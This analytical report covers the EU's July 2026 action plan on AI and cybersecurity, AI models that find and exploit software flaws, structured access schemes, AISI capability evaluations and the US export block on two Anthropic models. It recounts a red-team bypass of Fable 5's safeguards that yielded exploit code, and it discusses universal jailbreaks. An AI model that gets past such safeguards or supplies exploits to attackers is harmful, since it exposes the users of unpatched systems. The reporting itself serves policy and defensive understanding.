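# The European Commission's Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence (July 2026)

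## What the plan is and the terms needed to follow it

On 7 July 2026 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, adopted its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, which addresses AI models that can find and exploit flaws in software. A week earlier the United States had lifted an export block that had taken two such models offline worldwide. The plan is twelve pages long and has three parts, called pillars: making the most capable models safe and available to European defenders, preparing European organisations for attacks that use AI, and building more of the technology in Europe. The pillars contain nine numbered measures, called key actions, and all but one have a date in 2026 or 2027. None of them is new legislation. A law firm's summary, REVERA's *European Commission Presents Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan*, describes the plan as creating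 no new obligations and setting out how the Commission will apply existing laws.

The Commission uses "frontier" to describe the most advanced AI models available or under development at a given time. Most of the other terms come from computer security and predate these models.

### From a flaw to its repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, for example to read private files or take over a machine. An exploit is the code or method that makes use of the flaw. Turning a known flaw into a working exploit used to take a specialist. Large programs contain many vulnerabilities that nobody knows about. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, attributes this in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* to decades in which looking for flaws was too expensive, too slow or less profitable than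 shipping new features.

*Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) distinguishes three ways of disclosing a newly found vulnerability. In direct disclosure, the finder and the maker of the software handle it privately, possibly without informing anyone else. In full disclosure, the finder publishes the details at once, possibly without warning the maker. In coordinated disclosure, now the normal practice, an intermediary helps the finder and the maker work together and often advises the public. Almost every version of coordinated disclosure also gives the maker a fixed period before the details are published to prepare a patch, which is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

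The last step is to install the patch, which is usually the job of the organisation that runs the software, such as a hospital, bank or ministry. It has to test the patch, roll it out in stages and be able to reverse it if something breaks. CERT-EU says this cycle typically takes large organisations 30 to 60 days.

The order of these steps matters. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosure, uses a model of six events: the maker learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users have installed it, the public knows, an exploit is public, and attacks happen. Only 70 sequences are possible, because some events depend on others (a fix must be ready before users can install it, for example). CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* ranks these sequences by twelve preferences, such as "fix ready before attacks". The best sequence is the order listed above, which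 satisfies all twelve, while the worst starts with attacks, ends with users installing the fix, and satisfies none.

Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, used the model to evaluate coordinated disclosure. If chance alone picked each event from those possible at that step, the worst sequence would occur in about 8% of cases and the best in about 0.3%, and a fix would be ready before the public knew of the flaw in about 11%. Among the 312 vulnerabilities in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), the fix came before disclosure in 86% of cases. The two percentages do not measure exactly the same event, but the gap is hard to attribute to luck. Makers usually get their head start, but users are not guaranteed one, because a fix protects them only once it is running.

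### What changes when only some steps get faster

In an invented example, two hospitals use the same file-sharing program. On day 0, a researcher finds a flaw and tells the maker. On day 30, the maker releases a patch and a notice explaining why it matters. The first hospital needs 20 days to install the patch and finishes on day 50, while the second needs 45 days and finishes on day 75.

After the release on day 30, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what the maker changed and work backwards to the flaw. The table shows how long each hospital stays open to attack under three assumptions about how quickly attackers work.

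| Attackers' position | Exploit ready | First hospital, patched on day 50 | Second hospital, patched on day 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They need 30 days to work back from the patch | Day 60 | 0 days | 15 days |
| With AI they need 2 days | Day 32 | 18 days | 43 days |
| With AI they find the flaw themselves, before the patch | Day 10 | 40 days | 65 days |

The first hospital goes from safe to exposed only because someone else sped up, since neither hospital gets slower from one row to the next. In the last row, there is also no patch for 20 days, so even a hospital that installs every patch at once would be open to attack during that time. A flaw that attackers use before a patch exists is called a zero-day.

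If the maker also uses AI and releases the patch on day 5 instead of day 30, attackers who find flaws on their own now get their exploit from the patch, on day 7, and the hospitals' exposure to them falls from 40 and 65 days to 18 and 43. For attackers who wait for patches and work backwards, everything happens 25 days sooner, but the hospitals are still exposed for 18 and 43 days. Only faster installation, or a stopgap such as a network filter that blocks the attack in the meantime, shortens that exposure. The European Commission accepts this in the plan, where it calls applying fixes a greater challenge than disclosing vulnerabilities or releasing patches.

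One measure of how close the real world is to the bottom row is the time from disclosure to exploitation. CERT-EU cites a Google estimate that the mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days, meaning that on average attacks now begin before a patch exists. That average needs some care. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined public records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found a dated patch for only 15.7%. After excluding unreliable dates and cases where they could not tell whether the patch or the exploitation came first, they found 59 vulnerabilities with a patch recorded after exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days, and 307 with the patch recorded first, by a median of 188 days.

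This does not show that patches usually come out before attacks begin, because most of the exploitation dates record when a catalogue listed the vulnerability, sometimes years after the first attack. But Bonhomme and Dulaunoy make a good case against using a single average, since it mixes flaws attacked before any fix existed with flaws attacked long after. A mean of minus seven days is compatible with many victims having failed to install an available patch, though the records are too limited to estimate how many.

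Publishing a vulnerability can also expose more users to attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also cite an older study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before disclosure. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaws became public, and the volume of attacks then rose by as much as 100,000 times. Secrecy had protected most users until then, but not those the first attackers targeted.

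### One model, two uses

A model that can find the line in a large program that lets an intruder in is as useful to the program's maker as to the intruder. Defenders often need a working exploit as well as the finding, because models report flaws that are not there and an exploit is the most convincing proof that a flaw is real. A provider that trains its model to find flaws but refuse to write exploits will therefore often hinder defenders as well as attackers.

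CERT-EU has built a tool that shows how much defence and attack have in common. Several AI agents, each assigned to one class of vulnerability, study a system, look for flaws, exploit them, write a patch for each confirmed flaw and report the result. CERT-EU passed its findings to the software's maintainers, but an attacker could follow the same steps and stop before the patch. CERT-EU used publicly available models, along with expertise that in its view "any well-resourced adversary already possesses".

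Defenders have the heavier burden, however. An attacker needs only one working exploit and loses little if an attempt fails, while a defender has to check every finding, repair each real flaw correctly and test the repair. But software makers can search their own code before they release it, and attackers can't exploit a flaw that was removed before release.

Structured access aims to shift this balance towards defenders. The provider of a capable model releases it in stages and under conditions, only to vetted users, so that defenders can use it before attackers do. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this "differential access" and describes three levels. For low-risk capabilities, developers promote use as widely as they can. For riskier ones, they check who each customer is and control which functions that customer can use. For the most dangerous, they refuse access by default and admit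 only a few selected defenders. Examples of such programmes are Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives chosen organisations a model for defensive work, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which verifies users' identities and sorts them into tiers.

Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start, but only until attackers have something comparable. *Asymmetry by Design* lists three ways they could get it: using openly available models just behind the frontier, stealing a model, or developing their own. A restriction that also shuts out most defenders can therefore backfire, because those defenders won't have the tool when attackers get an equivalent. The European Commission accepts that safety may justify restricting a model, but objects that providers, often outside Europe, decide who gets access by criteria they frequently do not explain.

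### The bodies involved

The European Commission proposes EU laws, manages EU programmes and enforces some of the rules itself. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. In a parliamentary answer reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, said the office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's in-house scientific service.

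ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, advises governments and organisations across the Union and has a part in most of the key actions. CERT-EU, a separate body with a narrower job, helps the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies to prevent and deal with attacks.

The Member States, the 27 countries of the Union, hold much of the practical power. National authorities supervise hospitals, energy companies and other critical operators. The Commission cannot patch a hospital's computers or order a national authority to do so by a set deadline. The countries coordinate through the NIS Cooperation Group, which also includes the Commission and ENISA. The group's work can be routine. In May 2026, for example, it agreed on standard forms for reporting cyber incidents (European Commission, *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting*, 2026).

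The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of national ministers, normally adopt EU laws together. The Council also issues conclusions, which state a political position. According to the Council's *Conclusions and resolutions of the Council*, these are not legally binding, but ministers can use them to invite the Commission to propose a law.

### Regulations, directives and communications

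A regulation applies in full across the European Union without national parliaments having to pass it into their own law. The AI Act is a regulation, as is the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and hardware products. The EU's *Types of legislation* defines a directive as a law that sets a goal every country must reach but lets each devise its own laws for reaching it. NIS2, the main EU law on cybersecurity in critical sectors, is a directive. An energy company therefore complies with NIS2 by following its own country's legislation, and a government that passes that legislation late delays the effect of the whole directive there.

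The action plan is a communication. *Atypical acts*, a guide from the EU's official legal database, EUR-Lex, describes communications as papers that generally present new policy programmes and places them outside the treaty's list of legal acts. The Commission can issue one quickly because it needs no vote in the Parliament or the Council. It can use a communication to announce what its own departments will do, but not to impose duties on anybody else. A company therefore breaks no law by ignoring the action plan. Under the AI Act, however, a company that neglects its duties to limit the large-scale risks of its most capable models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

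## April to early June 2026: AI that finds software flaws, and Europe's requests for access

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview and gave selected organisations access to it through Project Glasswing. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. According to the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. No EU institution was among the launch partners, and none received an offer of access until the end of May.

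### What the model did

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple testing method. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection and asked the model, in a single paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. The researchers ran many copies of the model at once and gave each a different file, so that the copies would not find the same flaw hundreds of times. They started with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. At the end, another copy went through the reports and filtered out flaws that were real but trivial.

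One of the results was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When OpenBSD sends data, it keeps a list of the stretches the receiving computer has not yet acknowledged. An attacker can send an acknowledgement whose starting number is about two billion away from any valid one. At that distance OpenBSD's 32-bit arithmetic overflows, so the system treats the number as both below the unacknowledged stretch and above everything acknowledged so far. It deletes the only entry on the list, then tries to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and the machine crashes.

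A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The model's ability to write exploits was a bigger change. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Firefox's makers had already patched these flaws, so the exploits did not threaten anyone with an up-to-date browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability as one of the main reasons for restricting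 the model. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to write exploits. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other companies could expect their models to gain it too.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Eleven American organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could search for flaws in their own programs and in open source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

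Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners were to share what they learned "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days. It also donated $4 million to open source organisations, whose maintainers would have to deal with many of the findings. In October 2026 it moved Glasswing's members into a broader programme with three levels of access.

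### How many of the flaws were real

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May in an update, again titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most news reports repeated its figure of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two grades, which the partners had found mainly in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of them. Outsiders could not check the total because Anthropic withheld most of the details to protect users who had not yet updated.

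Anthropic's search of more than 1,000 open source projects is better documented. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real (90.6%) and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical (62.4%). If the rest are similar, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be confirmed as high or critical.

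These results are weaker than those Anthropic reported in April, when reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. In the May sample, which is much larger and probably the better guide, reviewers confirmed only 69% of the real flaws as high or critical. This suggests that the model is usually right that a flaw exists but overrates the severity of nearly a third of real flaws.

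Far fewer flaws had gone all the way from discovery to patch. The table covers open source findings of every severity. Its May column combines Anthropic's update with figures that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November column comes from the dashboard itself, which also includes findings by other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

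| Open source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches odd. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details. Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that anyone can later check that the details match. But the fingerprint proves only that Anthropic had the finding at the time, and doesn't show whether the flaw matters.

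Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers still had most of their 90 days left to act, some patched flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The November figures suggest that the 90-day window was a minor factor. By then it had long closed for the 1,596 reports made by 22 May, but at least 967 of them still had no known patch, since only 629 patches were known in total. Some of these reports may not need one, because Anthropic had forwarded 1,129 of the May reports without checking them first. Still, the number of reports without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 in May to 4,458 in November, as one would expect if maintainers were overloaded.

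### How long a task a model can complete

The Commission's action plan cites a different kind of evidence, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* sets out a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In each task, which is self-contained, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. A task's length is the time a human expert would need for it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

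In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. Over a year, the time horizon would grow about 2.8-fold at the earlier rate and about 5.9-fold at the later one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were well above even the faster trend. AISI does not know whether they are a one-off jump or the start of an even faster trend.

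The 4.7-month estimate is based on only a few models, but leaving out any one of them keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups get similar results. Data from the research organisation METR imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software tasks in general. Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

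The newest models are harder to measure. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what models can do but allows it to compare them over time. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Even with it, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the test shows little about this model except that it has reached the top of the scale.

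AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. A later version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, and nobody defends the network. AISI had already described the model as a step up in a field that was improving fast anyway in its April report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

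Progress since then has been quick. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. The range has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

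### Whether other models could already do it

If cheaper models could already do what Mythos Preview did, restricting it would protect nobody, and Europe would lose little by going without it. Schneier pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that anyone could use GPT-5.5. He added that a smaller, cheaper model was just as good if its user gave it more help. Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to catch up. But within weeks GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026).

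Part of the disagreement comes from treating finding flaws and writing exploits as one skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) considers them separately and comes to different conclusions about each.

The sceptics have a good case when it comes to finding flaws. The start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier once someone has found it. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI did find that serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 262% above the 2025 level in May. But the organisations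 were also spending far more on searching for flaws, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of them.

The evidence on exploits favours Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the tests in which the two models looked equal had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing's members received. Epoch AI also found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and judged severity better. This may have helped defenders more than a longer list of flaws would have, because maintainers had such a large backlog.

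Restricting the model therefore gave its users an advantage, but probably a short one, mainly because anyone can download and run open-weight models and remove their safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to 10 months through most of 2025. Those closed models were older than Mythos Preview, so the comparisons do not show how long open models would take to match it.

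The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3's developer then released the model for download, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest leading models.

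### Europe asks for access

European defenders could start looking for flaws without Mythos Preview, as CERT-EU's own tool shows. But they lacked access to it, the best model for writing exploits, while mainly American organisations had it. Outside the United States, AISI had been able to test the model, as heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported, but no EU body had.

OpenAI moved first, offering the Commission access to its model GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission that the company had also begun contacting Member States. He said the aim was to make sure that Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure "are properly defended". A week earlier, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA to discuss the risks of Mythos, reportedly because the invitation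 came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes both events.

At the end of May, Commission officials went to San Francisco to learn more about the model and ask for EU access to it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported this on 1 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* described the decision as the end of a weeks-long standoff.

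The next day Anthropic announced a wider expansion in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. This brought the programme to about 200 organisations. Each new organisation would have to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need tools of this kind.

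### What was still open in early June

According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access to the model Anthropic had offered, and the EU still had to set up a secure way of using it. A source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said the priority was to agree on terms and on a framework "guaranteeing secure access".

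One open point was how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used the model, heise reported, citing the Financial Times. Participants reach the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so anyone who wants it to examine a program normally has to send the code to an American company's servers. The model's answers may list unpatched vulnerabilities. A provider that can read this traffic can watch for misuse, but it also learns where its customer is vulnerable. Anthropic had reason to worry about who else might gain access to the model through ENISA.

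There is less evidence about the White House's role in foreign access before June. In April Anthropic said that it was in "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about what the model could do in attack and defence. It also argued that the United States and its allies had to keep a decisive lead in AI. In June Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others. These statements show that Anthropic consulted the government, but not that it needed permission to admit a foreign organisation or that anyone in the White House had approved or refused the offer to ENISA. The US export block later in June ended that offer, and ENISA got access only in September.

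## June 2026: the United States blocks two models and lifts the block

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence before any foreign national could use them, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. The department lifted the requirement after 18 days. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 for everyone, but Mythos 5 only for organisations in the United States.

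Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that could help an attacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards might therefore reach abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for vetted defenders.

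| Date | US licence requirement | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | General release | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Both models, for all foreign nationals | Offline | Offline |
| 26 June | Dropped for Mythos 5 at listed organisations | Offline | More than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | Lifted for both models | Back on 1 July | Still only US organisations |

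### A voluntary scheme and a compulsory licence

The United States had no licensing system for AI models when these two came out, and the White House had just decided against creating one. On 2 June President Donald Trump had issued an executive order on advanced AI and security that directs federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early (S&P Global, 2026). The order explicitly avoids licensing. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* credits this to the White House adviser David Sacks, who feared that the biggest AI companies would shape a licensing regime to suit themselves.

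Anthropic had already taken part in testing of this kind. In the weeks before the launch, its staff, the US government, the UK's AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

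Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Under US export rules, the department can use one to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence to export something. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the department had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this letter the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

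The licence requirement also applied inside the United States, because US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. A German engineer in California could therefore have kept using Fable 5 with permanent residence, but not on a temporary work visa. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

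This is why a rule about nationality led to a shutdown for everyone. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have left the engineer on the work visa connected. Many people also use a model without logging in, through a company's internal tools or automated agents, and Greenberg Traurig warned that a foreign employee's use of such a tool could count as an export. Andrew Reddie (2026) remarks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But Anthropic had 90 minutes to act and faced criminal penalties for a mistake, so it had few other options that evening.

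### Whether using a model is an export

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain". Lutnick cited two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet Lutnick applied the requirement to foreign nationals of every country, including allies, and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

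A more basic difficulty is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on those servers. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

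The government could answer that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it because of distillation, in which someone sends it huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with reverse engineering ordinary software. With much effort, a skilled person can recover source code from a finished program, but the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs. If that possibility does not make a program count as controlled source code, it is hard to see why distillation should lead to a different result for a model.

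Rozenshtein considers a different argument, that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build cyberattack tools. This fits the wording of the rules better, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such answers, which was in dispute. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

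The legal case was therefore strong for employees who could handle the weights but weak for ordinary users, who were the great majority of those affected. On 18 June several members of the House asked the department to name its legal powers and explain how it had evaluated the models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court. The department lifted the controls a week later.

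### The reasons for the block

Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter. Officials supplied them afterwards, mostly without giving their names, and their accounts changed over the month.

The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which spent two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, has made clear that it concerned Fable 5. An official had first told Axios that the bypass affected Mythos, which was either a mistake or a loose use of the name.

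The same official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release before imposing the block, without success. Rozenshtein sets out Sacks's account, in which officials asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. On 12 June Anthropic said the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of a bypass. The government's and Anthropic's accounts could both be true, because a company might well refuse to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people if it had only verbal evidence of a problem.

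The official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had secured its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This reason did not depend on the bypass, and it drew attention to a claim Senator Mark Warner had made on 11 June. He said the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), Joshua Rudd, had reported that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

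Later accounts were less dramatic. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official told an Economist journalist that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a controlled exercise in which authorised testers attack a network to find its weaknesses. On 23 June the Associated Press cited an official who said that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time (The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*). Both accounts come from unnamed officials with an interest in calming people down, but they are more plausible than Warner's second-hand version because they fit Glasswing's purpose.

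Even the milder version gives a government good reason to want time for repairs. But Warner spoke only two days after the release of Mythos 5, so the testers probably used mainly the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not name.

Another explanation for the block was that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Joseph Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this claim came from a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said other departments had not conducted a review and that none was required. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the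 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models (S&P Global). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### Anthropic's reply and the experts' letter

Anthropic complied at once and called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the bypass was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. It also argued that every safeguard in the industry has some weakness, so no company could release a new model if a finding like this were enough for a recall. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a release, but it wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

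Security specialists sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter that over 40 people had signed by 14 June, including the head of the security company Sophos and a security researcher at Nvidia (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). The number of signatories later passed 80, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Anthropic models and Chinese models could do the same things.

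Anthropic later tested this claim. It found that several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result and did not describe how it ran the test, for example whether it told the models where to look. But an outside researcher who had seen Amazon's findings reached a similar view. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes her as saying that Amazon's team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". Anthropic has the stronger argument about the reported incident.

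It is less convincing about what might have happened next. Stamos tried to reassure people about Fable 5 by telling Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such demonstrations into complete attacks that run by themselves. But Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so an official who saw a first small gap in those safeguards could reasonably ask how much wider it might get. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, though no tester had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

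Hoefer distinguishes two principles a government might follow. It can control a model only if the model adds to what attackers already have, or it can control any model with a dangerous ability. The second principle is easier to apply, and there is a serious argument for it, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. The order fits neither principle well. The Amazon report was too weak a reason to act under the first. The second would also have required restricting GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable to Mythos Preview, but the government reportedly had no plans to control other models.

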